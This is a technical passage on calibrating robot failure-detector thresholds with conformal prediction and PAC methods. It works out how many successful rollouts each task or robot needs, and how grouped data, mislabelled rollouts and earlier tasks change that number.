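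At a 10% false-alarm target, Learn-then-Test certified none of the 14 runs. The threshold had to lie above the score of every successful calibration rollout, or all but one in the larger calibration sets. Certifying even a 10% early-detection rate at such a threshold would have required the detector to catch about a fifth of the calibration failures early.

At higher targets, between 7 and 10 runs received a certificate. Podolinsky and colleagues report that the highest early-detection target that at least half of the runs could support was 15% at a false-alarm target of 15%, 35% at 20%, and 65% at 50%.

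On fresh rollouts of the seen tasks, both targets held in every certified run, but the certified thresholds caught considerably fewer failures early than the conformal thresholds did. At the 20% target, the certified thresholds flagged 10.4% of successes on average and caught 58% of failures early, while the conformal thresholds flagged 19.2% and caught 73%. At the 15% target, the gap in failures caught early was wider, 39% against 65%. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the averages for Learn-then-Test leave out the runs it could not certify, and the detector probably ranked rollouts worse in those.

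The two targets together also give a lower limit on the share of alarms that are genuine. With a false alarm rate of 20% and an early detection rate of 35%, that limit is 71% at the failure rate of these rollouts, but only 8% for a robot that fails once in twenty attempts.

The real-robot experiments had too little data to certify a low false-alarm rate. With 12 to 14 calibration successes, even a threshold above all their scores can be certified only for false-alarm rates of about 35% to 39% or more. To certify a 10% early-detection rate as well, the detector would have to catch at least 8 of roughly 22 calibration failures early. Podolinsky and colleagues report that no pair of targets could be certified in at least half of the real-robot runs.

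### Why the certified thresholds did better on unseen tasks

At false-alarm targets of 15% and above, the certified thresholds met the target on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of certified runs, depending on the target, compared with 0% to 21% of runs for conformal thresholds and 0% to 29% for functional bands. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the maximum for the baselines, which omits the 29% for functional bands. It also omits the 10% target, where the conformal threshold met the target in half the runs and Learn-then-Test returned no threshold.

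These shares compare methods at the same stated target. Each cell in the next table gives the average share of unseen-task successes that the thresholds actually flagged, followed by the average share of failures they caught early.

| False-alarm target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test | Conformal threshold | Functional band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | none | 15.6% / 35.3% | 14.9% / 26.3% |
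| 15% | 7 of 14 | 9.8% / 27.1% | 25.8% / 50.7% | 21.9% / 32.8% |
| 20% | 7 of 14 | 15.5% / 37.0% | 37.2% / 61.8% | 30.7% / 47.0% |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 22.7% / 49.2% | 48.7% / 72.1% | 42.5% / 57.5% |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 24.5% / 50.6% | 56.9% / 77.3% | 54.1% / 67.3% |
| 40% | 10 of 14 | 43.3% / 66.6% | 69.8% / 84.9% | 74.0% / 80.2% |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 59.2% / 77.6% | 79.2% / 89.8% | 83.1% / 87.2% |

Learn-then-Test at a 20% target performed almost identically to the conformal threshold at 10%. At 30% it matched the conformal threshold at 15%, and at 50% it came close to the conformal threshold at 30%. This is expected, because both methods set a constant threshold on the same score and can differ only in how high they set it.

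Learn-then-Test's better record therefore seems to come from its higher thresholds, and an operator could get much the same result by setting the conformal rule's target to about half the false-alarm rate they can accept. If false-alarm rates across runs followed a bell curve with the reported mean and spread, the conformal thresholds set for 10% would stay below 20% in about 64% of runs. The same calculation gives 67% for Learn-then-Test with a 20% target, which actually stayed below 20% in 5 of 7 runs. The evidence is limited because the 14 runs include only ten distinct sets of unseen tasks.

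The functional band did worse than both constant thresholds on this detector. At a 20% target, it flagged more successful rollouts and caught fewer failures early than the conformal threshold did at 15%.

Learn-then-Test does have the advantage of returning no threshold when the data cannot support the targets. This happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target, and alerted the operator that the detector or the calibration set was inadequate. The conformal rule returned a threshold in those runs with no warning. But all the calibration data came from seen tasks, so Learn-then-Test cannot detect that a new task will shift the scores. On unseen tasks, the early-detection targets held in only 57% to 90% of certified runs.

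### Guaranteeing the miss rate from failures

If a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm, an operator can calibrate on failures instead of successes. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) do this for warning systems in driving and robotic grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their driving system predicts where nearby vehicles will go and warns when the predicted distance is too small. They set the distance threshold using past situations that became unsafe.

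Applied to a failure score, Luo and colleagues' method ranks a new failure's peak score among those of the calibration failures. If the threshold is the lowest calibration peak, the detector has a 1/(n + 1) chance of missing a new failure, where n is now the number of calibration failures. Guaranteeing a miss rate of ε therefore takes about 1/ε failures, and they recommend about 1.5/ε − 1, which is 29 for a 5% miss rate. Like the conformal rule for false alarms, this guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

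They argue that an average guarantee is better suited to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, than to a company with a large fleet, whose warnings might all fail together. Their estimate that a PAC guarantee needs on the order of 1/ε² examples comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With the exact binomial rule, 45 failures are enough for a 5% miss rate at 90% confidence.

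Luo and colleagues also prove that a rule that uses only the rank of a new score among the scores of n past failures, and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε, has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. With nine failures and a 5% miss rate, at least half of all safe situations trigger a warning, however good the score is. The same argument applies when the threshold is set from n successes to meet a false-alarm target α. The detection rate is then at most (n + 1)α, or 50% with four successes and a 10% target. Reaching 50% would take a perfect score, and the operator would have to use the highest of the four success scores as the threshold and switch the detector off at random for half of all rollouts.

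Calibrating on failures reduces missed failures but raises more false alarms. One failure with an unusually low peak score can lower the threshold so far that the detector flags most successes. In the bell-curve model with an ROC-AUC of 86.8, a threshold at the lowest of 19 failures would typically flag 59% of successes. Luo and colleagues report false-alarm rates below 1% in many of their setups, which requires a score that separates safe from unsafe situations much better than the one in this model.

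A detector that learns from failures normally needs some for training and others for calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) can use the same few unsafe rollouts, 25 for example, for both. A person watches the robot and stops it when it becomes unsafe, and the system stores the state at that moment. The system later raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a certain distance of a stored state.

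To set the cut-off distance, Feldman and colleagues treat a new unsafe state as one more member of the stored set and measure how far each member lies from its nearest neighbour among the others. Because every member is treated the same way, the new state's distance is equally likely to take any rank, so the rank argument holds even though the stored states also define the detector. This approach usually requires a fresh calculation for every new state, but they prove that for nearest-neighbour distances a single cut-off, computed in advance, is enough. With 25 unsafe rollouts, the lowest miss rate this cut-off can guarantee on average is 1/26, or 3.8%.

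The guarantee from Feldman and colleagues covers the state at which the person stopped the robot, so the alarm might not come any earlier than the person would have acted. For an earlier alarm, they suggest stopping the robot early during data collection, or marking the state several steps before the failure as unsafe.

A miss-rate guarantee holds only for the mix of failures in the calibration set. Failed grasps made up 57% of failures on VLA-TuG's real robot and 9% in one of its simulated benchmarks. A threshold that misses 2% of failed grasps and 9% of all other failures would miss 5% of failures overall with the first mix and 8.4% with the second.

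## How many successful episodes each task or robot must supply

The table gives the minimum number of successful episodes needed for calibration, which depends on the target rate and the guarantee the operator wants. A finite conformal threshold meets the target rate on average over calibration sets. The two PAC columns are for a threshold that meets it with 90% or 95% confidence. The numbers in brackets are the average number of attempts a robot with a 36% success rate would need to get that many successes.

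| Target (α) | Any finite conformal threshold | PAC, δ = 0.1 | PAC, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 (11) | 11 (30) | 14 (39) |
| 10% | 9 (25) | 22 (61) | 29 (80) |
| 5% | 19 (52) | 45 (124) | 59 (162) |

At each minimum, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so one success with an unusually high score can set it so high that the detector never raises an alarm. For a 10% target with 90% confidence, collecting 38 successes instead of 22 lets a team use the second-highest score. At the same success rate, 38 successes take about 105 attempts.

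A loose formula can make the budget far too large. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give the condition behind the first column in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for control engineers. For the PAC guarantee, they recommend the Hoeffding version for general use, which needs 135 successes instead of 22 at α = δ = 0.1. They mention a variant based on the incomplete beta function that avoids the extra successes, but refer readers elsewhere for it.

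### From successes to attempts

On average, the number of attempts needed is the number of successes required divided by the robot's success rate. Podolinsky and colleagues tested a policy that succeeded in 145 of 399 attempts on their real robot, or 36%. At that rate, 22 successes take about 61 attempts and 59 take about 162. If each attempt and its reset take five minutes, that is about 5 hours of robot time for 22 successes and 13.5 hours for 59. An unlucky run can take longer, so an operator who wants a 90% chance of reaching 22 successes should plan for 74 attempts.

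Success rates differ widely between tasks. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calibrated a detector on 19 successes from each of four surgical tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot. In 20 trial runs of each task, the policies succeeded 10, 14, 15 and 20 times. At those rates, collecting 19 successes would take about 38, 27, 25 and 19 attempts. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Ten successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 30% to 70%, so the hardest task could have taken between 27 and 64 attempts.

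A team can also count attempts it makes for another purpose. Agia suggests collecting the calibration set while validating the policy before deployment. Fifty validation attempts at a 36% success rate would yield about 18 successes, enough for a conformal threshold at 10% but four short of the 22 that a PAC guarantee needs. Agia collected 50 successful rollouts in each simulated setting and removed by hand those with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter. A team that discards one success in five this way needs a quarter more attempts, or about 76 instead of 61.

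Only successful rollouts by the policy itself should count towards the number required. Recorded demonstrations may be more readily available, and Podolinsky and colleagues had 510 for their eight real-robot tasks, with at least 50 for each. But a person controls the robot in a demonstration, and the scores can be higher or lower than the policy's. When Agia calibrated STAC on demonstrations, the detector flagged successful rollouts as failures, which he attributes to the policy reaching states that its demonstrations do not cover. With Huang and colleagues' detector, successful policy rollouts instead had median peak scores 2.2% to 8.4% lower than demonstrations, so a threshold set from demonstrations would probably have been too high.

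### When to stop collecting

An operator can safely collect rollouts until the robot has succeeded 22 times. If attempts are independent, the peak score of each success is a new draw from the same distribution, no matter how many failures came before it. The stopping point depends only on which attempts succeeded, so it doesn't bias the collected scores upward or downward.

Stopping after a fixed number of attempts is also valid, although the number of successes is then random. The operator can choose the target false-alarm rate after seeing that number, as long as they haven't looked at the scores. If time runs out with 15 successes, setting the threshold at their highest score keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 14.2% with 90% confidence.

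Stopping when the threshold looks right is unsound because the decision to stop then depends on the scores. For example, an operator might collect 22 successes and use the highest score as the threshold if it seems low enough, or otherwise continue to 38 and use the second-highest. Used alone, either rule has just under a 10% chance of exceeding a 10% false-alarm target, but the combined procedure can exceed it up to 14.3% of the time. An operator who wants the option to stop early can split δ between the two checks, which raises the required numbers of successes to 29 and 46.

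An operator who dislikes the first threshold, collects another 22 successes and keeps the lower of the two thresholds does worse, with an 18.7% chance of missing the target. Keeping the lowest threshold from five such sets raises that chance to 40%. The operator should instead fix the size of the combined set in advance, keep all the rollouts and apply the rule once to the whole set.

Stopping collection at a fixed time can introduce a smaller bias if the operator discards the rollout in progress. A long rollout is more likely than a short one to be under way at that moment, and if the detector adds up its score over time, long successes reach higher peaks. The discarded rollouts would therefore tend to have high scores, so the operator should let the last one finish.

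### Twenty new tasks at once

A team that introduces 20 new tasks, each with nine successes and a 10% false-alarm target, will almost certainly set some thresholds that exceed the target. Each threshold has a 39% chance of a realized false-alarm rate above 10%, so about eight of the 20 should be above target. Each also has a 13.4% chance of exceeding 20%. If the calibration sets are independent, the chance that at least one task exceeds 20% is 1 − 0.866²⁰, or about 94%. The worst of the 20 would typically have a rate of about 31%.

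Variation in the false-alarm rate between tasks matters less if one person answers the alarms for all 20 tasks. If each task has about the same number of successful episodes, that person's workload depends on the average false-alarm rate, which has a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points around 10%. Nine successes per task are therefore enough to plan staffing. If each task has its own operator, the operator whose task has a 31% false-alarm rate will soon ignore the detector.

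With 22 successes per task, each threshold meets the 10% target with 90% confidence. On average, about two of the 20 thresholds will miss it. There is an 87% chance that at least one misses and about a 96% chance that no more than four do.

To be 90% confident that all 20 tasks meet the target, the team can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ equally among the tasks. Each task then gets δ = 0.005 and needs 51 successes, the smallest n with 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.005. This works even if the calibration sets of different tasks are related, for example because the same person collected them on the same days. If the sets are independent, 50 successes per task are enough.

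| Aim for 20 tasks at α = 10% | Successes per task | Successes in all | Attempts at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate within the target | 9 | 180 | about 500 |
| Each task on target with 90% confidence | 22 | 440 | about 1,210 |
| All tasks on target with 90% confidence | 51 | 1,020 | about 2,810 |

The joint guarantee requires more than twice as many successful episodes per task as separate guarantees do, but the number per task rises slowly as tasks are added. With a hundred tasks, each would need 66 successes. Few teams can collect that many, so most would need to use some information from earlier tasks.

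### Repeated scenes, long sessions and one operator

The required number of episodes refers to independent successes. Rollouts from the same session share lighting, camera position and the way one person lays out the objects, so their scores tend to be similar. Thirty successes from one afternoon may contain much less information than 30 spread over a month.

A successful rollout counts as one success whether it has 50 time steps or 500. This is because the steps within a robot's run are correlated and therefore not exchangeable, as Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*.

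Survey statisticians use a simple formula for grouped data. If n successes come in groups of c, the effective sample size is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (c − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two rollouts of the same group. For a failure threshold, the relevant correlation is in whether each rollout peaks above the cut-off that 10% of all successes exceed. It is 0 if the rollouts are independent and 1 if they always fall on the same side. The next table applies the formula to 30 successes with ρ = 0.3, an assumed value. The last column gives the false-alarm rate that the highest score would support with 90% confidence.

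| Arrangement of 30 successes | Effective number | Supported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sessions of 1 | 30 | 7.4% |
| 15 sessions of 2 | 23 | 9.5% |
| 6 sessions of 5 | 14 | 15.5% |
| 3 sessions of 10 | 8 | 24.7% |
| 1 session of 30 | 3 | 52.5% |

Adding rollouts to each session soon stops helping. By this formula, three sessions are worth at most 3/0.3 = 10 independent successes, however long they run. To get the equivalent of 22 independent successes, a team needs 49 successes at five per session, which takes about ten sessions, or 29 successes at two per session.

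These figures are rough because the formula matches the variance of an average, while the guarantee depends on the chance that no calibration score lies above the cut-off. In the beta-binomial model of grouping, six sessions of five episodes are equivalent to 18 independent successes, not the 14 the formula gives, so the formula is too pessimistic there. A larger problem is that a handful of sessions is too few to estimate the correlation ρ well. It is safer to count only the sessions. If they are independent and similar in length, a threshold set at the highest score from k sessions misses the target with probability at most (1 − α)ᵏ, however strongly episodes within a session are correlated.

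The same reasoning applies to scene resets and operators. If an operator resets the scene to one of six layouts, the safe count is six, unless the robot will only face those layouts. If three people will run the robot, all three should collect successful episodes, because one person's habits in placing objects or wording instructions may affect the scores.

### Wrong labels and updated policies

A failure mislabelled as a success adds a high score to the calibration set. This raises the threshold, which keeps false alarms low but makes the detector miss more failures. If 2% of the rollouts labelled as successes are really failures, a set of 22 has a 36% chance of containing at least one. With so few successes, one wrong label can stop the detector from raising alarms.

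The opposite error, labelling genuine successes as failures, can break the guarantee. If a strict labeller rejects the clumsiest 5% of genuine successes, and these also have the highest scores, a threshold that flags 10% of the remaining successes will flag 14.5% of all genuine successes. Checking the label of only the highest-scoring rollout encourages this error, since the reviewer has a reason to reject it. It is better for a second person to watch every calibration video without seeing the scores.

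Each policy update requires a new set of successful episodes. The new policy moves differently, and a detector that takes the policy's internal state as input, such as SAFE, can score the same scene differently. Successes by the old policy are then no longer exchangeable with future ones. Ward and colleagues note that hardware wear and sensor drift can also undermine a threshold, even if the software stays the same.

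Updating only the detector takes much less work. If the team has stored the camera images, actions and internal states from the calibration rollouts, it can run the new detector on these recordings and recompute the threshold without moving the robot, provided it did not use them to train or tune that detector. Computing time is negligible. Podolinsky and colleagues retrained their detector in 6.8 seconds and recalibrated it in under 2 milliseconds.

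In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that compares what the cameras show with what a learned model predicts the robot's actions should produce. They say a team must re-evaluate it whenever the tasks, the observation system, the controller frequency or the detector's memory input changes.

### A second robot running the same task

A second robot must supply a full set of its own successes, for example 22 for a 10% target with 90% confidence. Even if it is the same model and runs the same policy, its camera may sit at a slightly different angle and its gripper may be more worn. Its successes can therefore score higher or lower than the first robot's, by an amount that can't be determined from the first robot's rollouts.

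Pooling the two robots' successes limits only their average false-alarm rate. If each robot supplies 11, the highest of the 22 scores can support an average rate of 10%, but one robot could have a rate of 2% and the other 18%. The average may be acceptable to a company that pays for every false alarm, but a person who works next to the second robot would still face the 18% rate.

A guarantee for a robot that has not yet been delivered would require sampling across robots, because successes from a single robot give no information about how much robots differ. One success from each of 22 randomly chosen robots would support a 10% false-alarm rate averaged over the whole production line.

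A simulator also counts as a different robot here. Successful episodes are easy to generate in simulation, but their contact forces, images and sensor noise differ from the real robot's. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which proposes a way for a VLA to abstain from acting, uses force thresholds derived in simulation. According to the paper, the central open question for deployment is whether these thresholds transfer to real robots.

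Testing the first robot's threshold on the second robot takes as many successful episodes as setting a new threshold. If the second robot has different cameras or a different arm, the operator should also score some of its failures, since the detector may be worse at ranking that robot's rollouts.

### What it costs to check a threshold

If an already fixed threshold flags none of 29 new successful episodes, its false-alarm rate is at most 10% with 95% confidence. Setting a new threshold with the same guarantee also takes 29 successful episodes, as the table shows. For a 5% limit, checking a threshold and setting one each take 59.

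A test that allows one false alarm needs 46 fresh successes, and a test that allows two needs 61. The team has to choose the number of successes in advance. If it plans for 29 with no alarms allowed, sees one alarm and extends the test to 46, a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 10% has a 7.2% chance of passing, instead of 4.7% under the original plan.

The test with 29 successes also rejects many good thresholds. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 5% passes only 23% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% passes only 56%. Calibration avoids this problem because it sets the threshold from the scores.

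Suppose a team has 51 successful episodes and wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 10%. It could calibrate the threshold on 22 episodes and check it on the other 29. The check passes only if the highest of all 51 scores is among the first 22, which has a 22/51, or 43%, chance of happening. If the team instead calibrates on all 51, it gets the guarantee without a separate check and can set the threshold at the second-highest score.

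New successful episodes are still useful for testing assumptions that the calibration data cannot test. For example, 29 successful episodes recorded in another week with a different operator can reveal a change in lighting or a mistake in the code.

Huang and colleagues checked thresholds with a 5% false-alarm target on 20 successes per task. With the wrist camera, the detector flagged none of the successes on three tasks and two on the fourth. With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate is at most 13.9% after no alarms in 20 successes and at most about 28% after two. The two alarms are not evidence of a fault, because when the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, a correctly calibrated detector flags two or more of the next 20 successes about 26% of the time.

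Checking the average guarantee directly on a real robot is impractical. In simulation, Lindemann and colleagues repeat the whole procedure 500 times, with new calibration data each time. Doing the same on a real robot, with 19 calibration successes and one test success per repetition, would require 10,000 successful episodes.

### Dividing rollouts between fitting and calibrating

An operator may also need rollouts to train the detector, choose its settings or estimate the shape of a time-varying band. Those rollouts don't count towards the budget. An operator needs the fewest rollouts on a new task when keeping a detector trained elsewhere, setting a constant threshold and using every success for calibration.

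Training a detector from scratch leaves few rollouts for calibration. Podolinsky and colleagues used 80% of their real-robot rollouts for training and validation, so only 12 to 14 successes remained for calibration. Adding the test rollouts would have raised that number to about 25, enough for a 10% target with 90% confidence, but would have left no rollouts for measuring the result.

Training a detector on simulated rollouts can free real successes for calibration. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained one detector entirely in simulation and calibrated it on real rollouts. In their tests, it detected failures better than a detector trained and calibrated on their smaller set of real rollouts. Their real-robot data, which included altered scenes and instructions, had 23 successes for training and 23 for calibration with one policy, and 38 and 31 with the other. If simulation supplied all the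 training data, the calibration sets could grow to 46 and 69. For a 10% target with 90% confidence, the threshold could then be the second-highest or fourth-highest score, respectively, instead of the highest. This would cover future rollouts only if they had the same mix of original and altered conditions.

Huang and colleagues computed the band's mean curve and spread from expert demonstrations, which left all 19 policy successes for setting its width. This keeps the guarantee because the demonstrations are used only for the curves. With the wrist camera, the band caught 87.5% of failures and flagged none of the 80 test successes, while the constant threshold caught 95.6% and flagged two. The 19 successes were therefore enough to set a band, but it was no better than the constant threshold on this detector.

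Liu and colleagues calculate CheckVLA's mean and spread from successful episodes that they don't use for calibration. *Foresight* (2026) calculates the mean curve, the spread and the quantile from the same successes, which requires fewer rollouts but loses the guarantee.

Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data between training and calibration by refitting the predictor for each new case, with that case included. Lindemann and colleagues set it aside in their survey because of the computation it requires. The nearest-neighbour method of Feldman and colleagues avoids that computation, but it calibrates on unsafe states and so does not reduce the number of successful episodes needed to meet a false-alarm target.

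The CheckVLA experiments allow a rough comparison between using rollouts to train the detector and using them to calibrate it. Liu and colleagues measured timely recall, the share of disturbances that the detector caught while a repair was still possible. Increasing the training set from 2,700 to 3,600 rollouts raised it from 75.6% to 77.9%. Increasing the calibration set from 300 to 400 successes raised it from 77.1% to 77.9%. Each added calibration rollout therefore raised recall about three times as much as each added training rollout. These differences are small and come from simulation. The ratio would also change with only a few dozen rollouts, because a poorly trained detector may not rank failures above successes.

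### Studies that vary the number of calibration rollouts

No published experiment on a physical robot seems to vary the number of calibration successes and measure the effect on the threshold. CheckVLA comes closest, in a simulated kitchen. Using a 5% target, Liu and colleagues kept the detector fixed, drew smaller calibration sets from a pool of 400 successes and averaged the results over 20 draws at each size.

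| Calibration successes | False-alarm rate | Timely recall | Task success under disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4% | 74.1% | 45.8% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 76.3% | 46.7% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| 400 | 4.8% | 77.9% | 47.6% |

The average false-alarm rate hardly changes, as expected from the rank rule. With 100 successes, the expected average is 4.95%, and the Beta law gives a standard deviation of about 2 points for a single set, so an average of 5.4% over 20 draws is within normal variation. Recall falls modestly with smaller sets. However, Liu and colleagues do not report the spread between draws, which matters most to someone who will collect only one set. Their smallest set is also five times the minimum for a 5% target, so the table does not cover the 5 to 50 successes that a robot task usually supplies.

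*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* varies the number of demonstrations instead of policy rollouts, also without a hardware test. At a 5% risk level, its conditional risk bound held 61% of the time with 5 demonstrations, 79% with 10, 85% with 25 and 86% with 50. Most of the gain came by 25 demonstrations, but the result concerns a different kind of guarantee and may not carry over to false alarms.

Huang and colleagues randomly split each task's 39 successes into 19 for calibration and 20 for testing, and repeated this 500 times without changing the number used for calibration. With the wrist camera, the detection rate averaged 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. This suggests that a detector that separates failures from successes well can work with a small calibration set. But the splits overlap heavily, and in 49% of them the highest of a task's 39 scores is in the calibration half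 and gives the same threshold. Results from newly collected sets of 19 would probably vary more.

A team with about 40 stored successes and some failures could run the missing experiment without new rollouts. It would draw calibration sets of 10, 20 and 30 successes, set a threshold from each, and record how much the detection rate varies. The spread in false alarms follows from the Beta law, but the spread in detections depends on the detector and the task, so the team has to measure it.

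## Using earlier tasks to need fewer rollouts

Five successes on a new task are too few to support a 10% target on their own, because even the conformal threshold needs nine. But a team that has run other tasks has some evidence of how much successful peak scores vary from task to task, which it can use if it treats the tasks, and not only the rollouts, as a sample.

### The largest threshold of nine earlier tasks

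Suppose a team knows the correct threshold for each of K earlier tasks, meaning the one that exactly 10% of that task's successes exceed. Suppose also that the earlier tasks and the new one are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to come in any order. The new task's correct threshold is then equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1, so it is the highest with probability 1/(K + 1). The largest earlier threshold is therefore high enough for the new task with probability at least K/(K + 1). With nine earlier tasks, that is at least 90%, without any rollouts on the new task.

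This applies the rank rule to tasks instead of rollouts, so a single extreme case again sets the threshold. In the earlier bell-curve model, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 86.8 catches 62% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose each task shifts the scores of its successes and failures together, and these shifts have half the standard deviation of success scores within a task. The largest of nine thresholds then typically catches about 33% of failures on an average task. If the two standard deviations are equal, it catches about 12%. A few rollouts would show where the new task's scores lie, so the team could often use a lower threshold.

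### Imitating the shortage on earlier tasks

*Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) uses the few examples this way. Its predictors return a set of possible answers, and leaving out the right answer corresponds to a false alarm from the failure detector.

1. Divide the earlier tasks into training tasks and calibration tasks.
2. On the training tasks, train a small network to guess a task's 1 − α quantile from a handful of its scores. The correct value comes from many more examples of the same task.
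3. On each calibration task, let the network guess from a handful of scores, then use the task's other examples to measure how often a score exceeds the guess plus a correction λ.
4. Average these rates over the calibration tasks and one imaginary task with a rate of 100%. Choose the smallest λ that keeps the average at or below α.
5. On the new task, set the threshold at the network's guess plus λ.

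The imaginary task stands in for the new one, as the + 1 does in the rank rule. The fewer the calibration tasks, the more it lowers the allowed false-alarm rate. For a 10% target, the allowed average rate is zero with nine calibration tasks, 5.3% with 19, and 8.2% with 49.

The guarantee holds on average over tasks, so a new task can have a much higher rate than α. Fisch and colleagues also give a version with a confidence parameter, but it accounts only for chance in which examples were drawn from the calibration tasks. With nine such tasks and 20 extra examples from each, its formula would subtract about 30 percentage points from the target, so it could not support a target of 10%.

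The test tasks were classifying images and sentences into ten classes, with 16 examples per class. At a 5% error target, ordinary conformal prediction returned all ten labels, as it must with fewer than 19 examples. The new method returned 3.8 labels on average for images and 1.65 for sentences. At a 10% target, the new method reduced the average from 4.22 to 2.85 for images and from 1.84 to 1.39 for sentences. Both methods used a score learned from earlier tasks, so the gain came from the threshold. Part of the gain at 10% came from rounding, because the ordinary rule's error rate with 16 examples is 5.9%, below the 10% target.

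### A guarantee for most tasks, or for each one

*PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) limits the share of new tasks on which the threshold breaks its target. It first applies the exact binomial rule to each earlier task's examples to get a threshold for that task. It then applies the rule to those thresholds to pick one that is high enough for most tasks. It uses any examples from the new task to adapt the score but keeps the threshold the same.

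To be 90% confident of keeping the false alarm rate at or below 10% on at least 80% of new tasks, a team needs 22 earlier tasks with 22 successful rollouts each, or 484 rollouts in all. Raising the share of new tasks to 90% takes 45 earlier tasks with 29 successful rollouts each, or 1,305 in all.

The image experiment used 500 calibration tasks with 2,500 examples each, though all 500 were combinations of the same 16 image classes. The method met its 10% error target on at least 90% of test draws. Pooling all the examples into one calibration set did not meet the target that often, and neither did Fisch and colleagues' method, which guarantees the error rate only on average. Calibrating on the new task alone gave much larger prediction sets, but the comparison was unfair because δ was set at 0.00001, which requires 110 examples for a 10% error rate, and this baseline had 100. At δ = 0.1,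 22 examples would have been enough.

A high threshold taken from other tasks can also make a detector miss many failures. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) studied probes, small classifiers that judge from a language model's internal state whether its answer is true. It trained them on six tasks and tested them on another. Average recall was 0.56 with ordinary conformal calibration and 0.24 with a multi-task version. According to the paper, the score itself did not transfer because the directions separating true from false answers differ between tasks.

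A guarantee for each task separately again requires the minimum number of examples for a conformal threshold. *Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) uses earlier tasks only to tune the predictor, then calibrates it on the new task by cross-validation. Its experiments used exactly the minimum, nine examples per task for a 10% target and four for a 20% target. In these tests, the new method, meta-XB, met its target, while Fisch and colleagues' approach fell short on some individual tasks. Learning from earlier tasks made the prediction sets smaller when the new task had up to about 40 examples, but ordinary calibration was preferable from about 80. For a failure detector with a 10% target, this means using earlier tasks to improve the score and still collecting nine successful rollouts of the new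 task.

### Hierarchical conformal prediction

A team can also use the raw scores from earlier tasks without training a second network. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume that groups are exchangeable and that observations are exchangeable within each group. To set a threshold, the team gives each of K earlier tasks a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its successes, and assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1), which belongs to the new task, to an infinitely high score. The threshold is the lowest peak score with a total weight of at most α above it.

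With 19 earlier tasks and a 10% target, the infinite score takes up 5%. The remaining 5% equals the weight of one task, so the threshold may flag every success on one earlier task and none on the other 18. The guarantee still holds because it concerns one success from a randomly chosen new task.

This method doesn't use successes from the new task. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) treats a group that already has observations as a separate problem, and one valid solution is to calibrate on that group's data alone. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines the new group's data with data from earlier groups. It uses half of the new group's observations to estimate the group's average and the rest to calibrate, and it treats every earlier group the same way.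 To make the groups comparable in size, it gives the new group the size of a randomly chosen earlier group and counts the new group's missing observations as infinitely high scores.

In a simulation with 20 earlier groups of 21 observations and a 10% target, the average prediction interval was 34.2 units wide with no observations from the new group, 27.5 with five, 21.2 with ten and 13.6 with 20. Without the step that estimates each group's average, the interval was still 26.7 units wide with 20 observations, so most of the narrowing came from estimating the new group's average. At a 5% target, the interval was infinitely wide until the new group had 14 observations.

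The method also requires that the number of successes from a task be unrelated to the distribution of the task's scores. Robot data can easily violate this, because a hard task yields fewer successes and may also have higher scores. A team can avoid the problem by collecting the same number of successes from every task, as long as it does not drop the tasks that take longer to reach that number.

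### Carrying the idea over to failure thresholds

The procedure below is built from these methods and does not come from a robot experiment. Suppose the new task will yield n successful rollouts, fewer than its target requires.

1. Freeze the detector and choose K earlier tasks that nobody used to train or tune it.
2. From each, draw n successes at random, and then one more.
3. Subtract the highest peak score among the n from the peak score of the extra success. Call the result the excess.
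4. Take the m-th highest of the K excesses as the margin, where m is α(K + 1) rounded down.
5. On the new task, set the threshold at the highest of its n peak scores plus the margin.

If the tasks are exchangeable, the rank argument applies to the excesses, so the next success causes a false alarm with probability at most α. With nine earlier tasks, a 10% target and five new successes, the margin is the largest excess. If that is 0.06 and the highest peak among the new successes is 0.41, the threshold is 0.47. This takes four fewer successes than the nine needed to calibrate on the new task alone, but the 10% limit now holds only on average over tasks.

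Using only one extra success per task wastes data, and Lee and colleagues' weighting can include all the remaining successes of each earlier task. If a team instead wants to limit the share of tasks that miss the target, it can find the smallest margin for each earlier task that keeps false alarms on that task's remaining successes within 10%, then use the largest of these margins. With K earlier tasks, the new task then meets the target with probability at least K/(K + 1), if each earlier task has enough successes left to measure its false alarm rate accurately.

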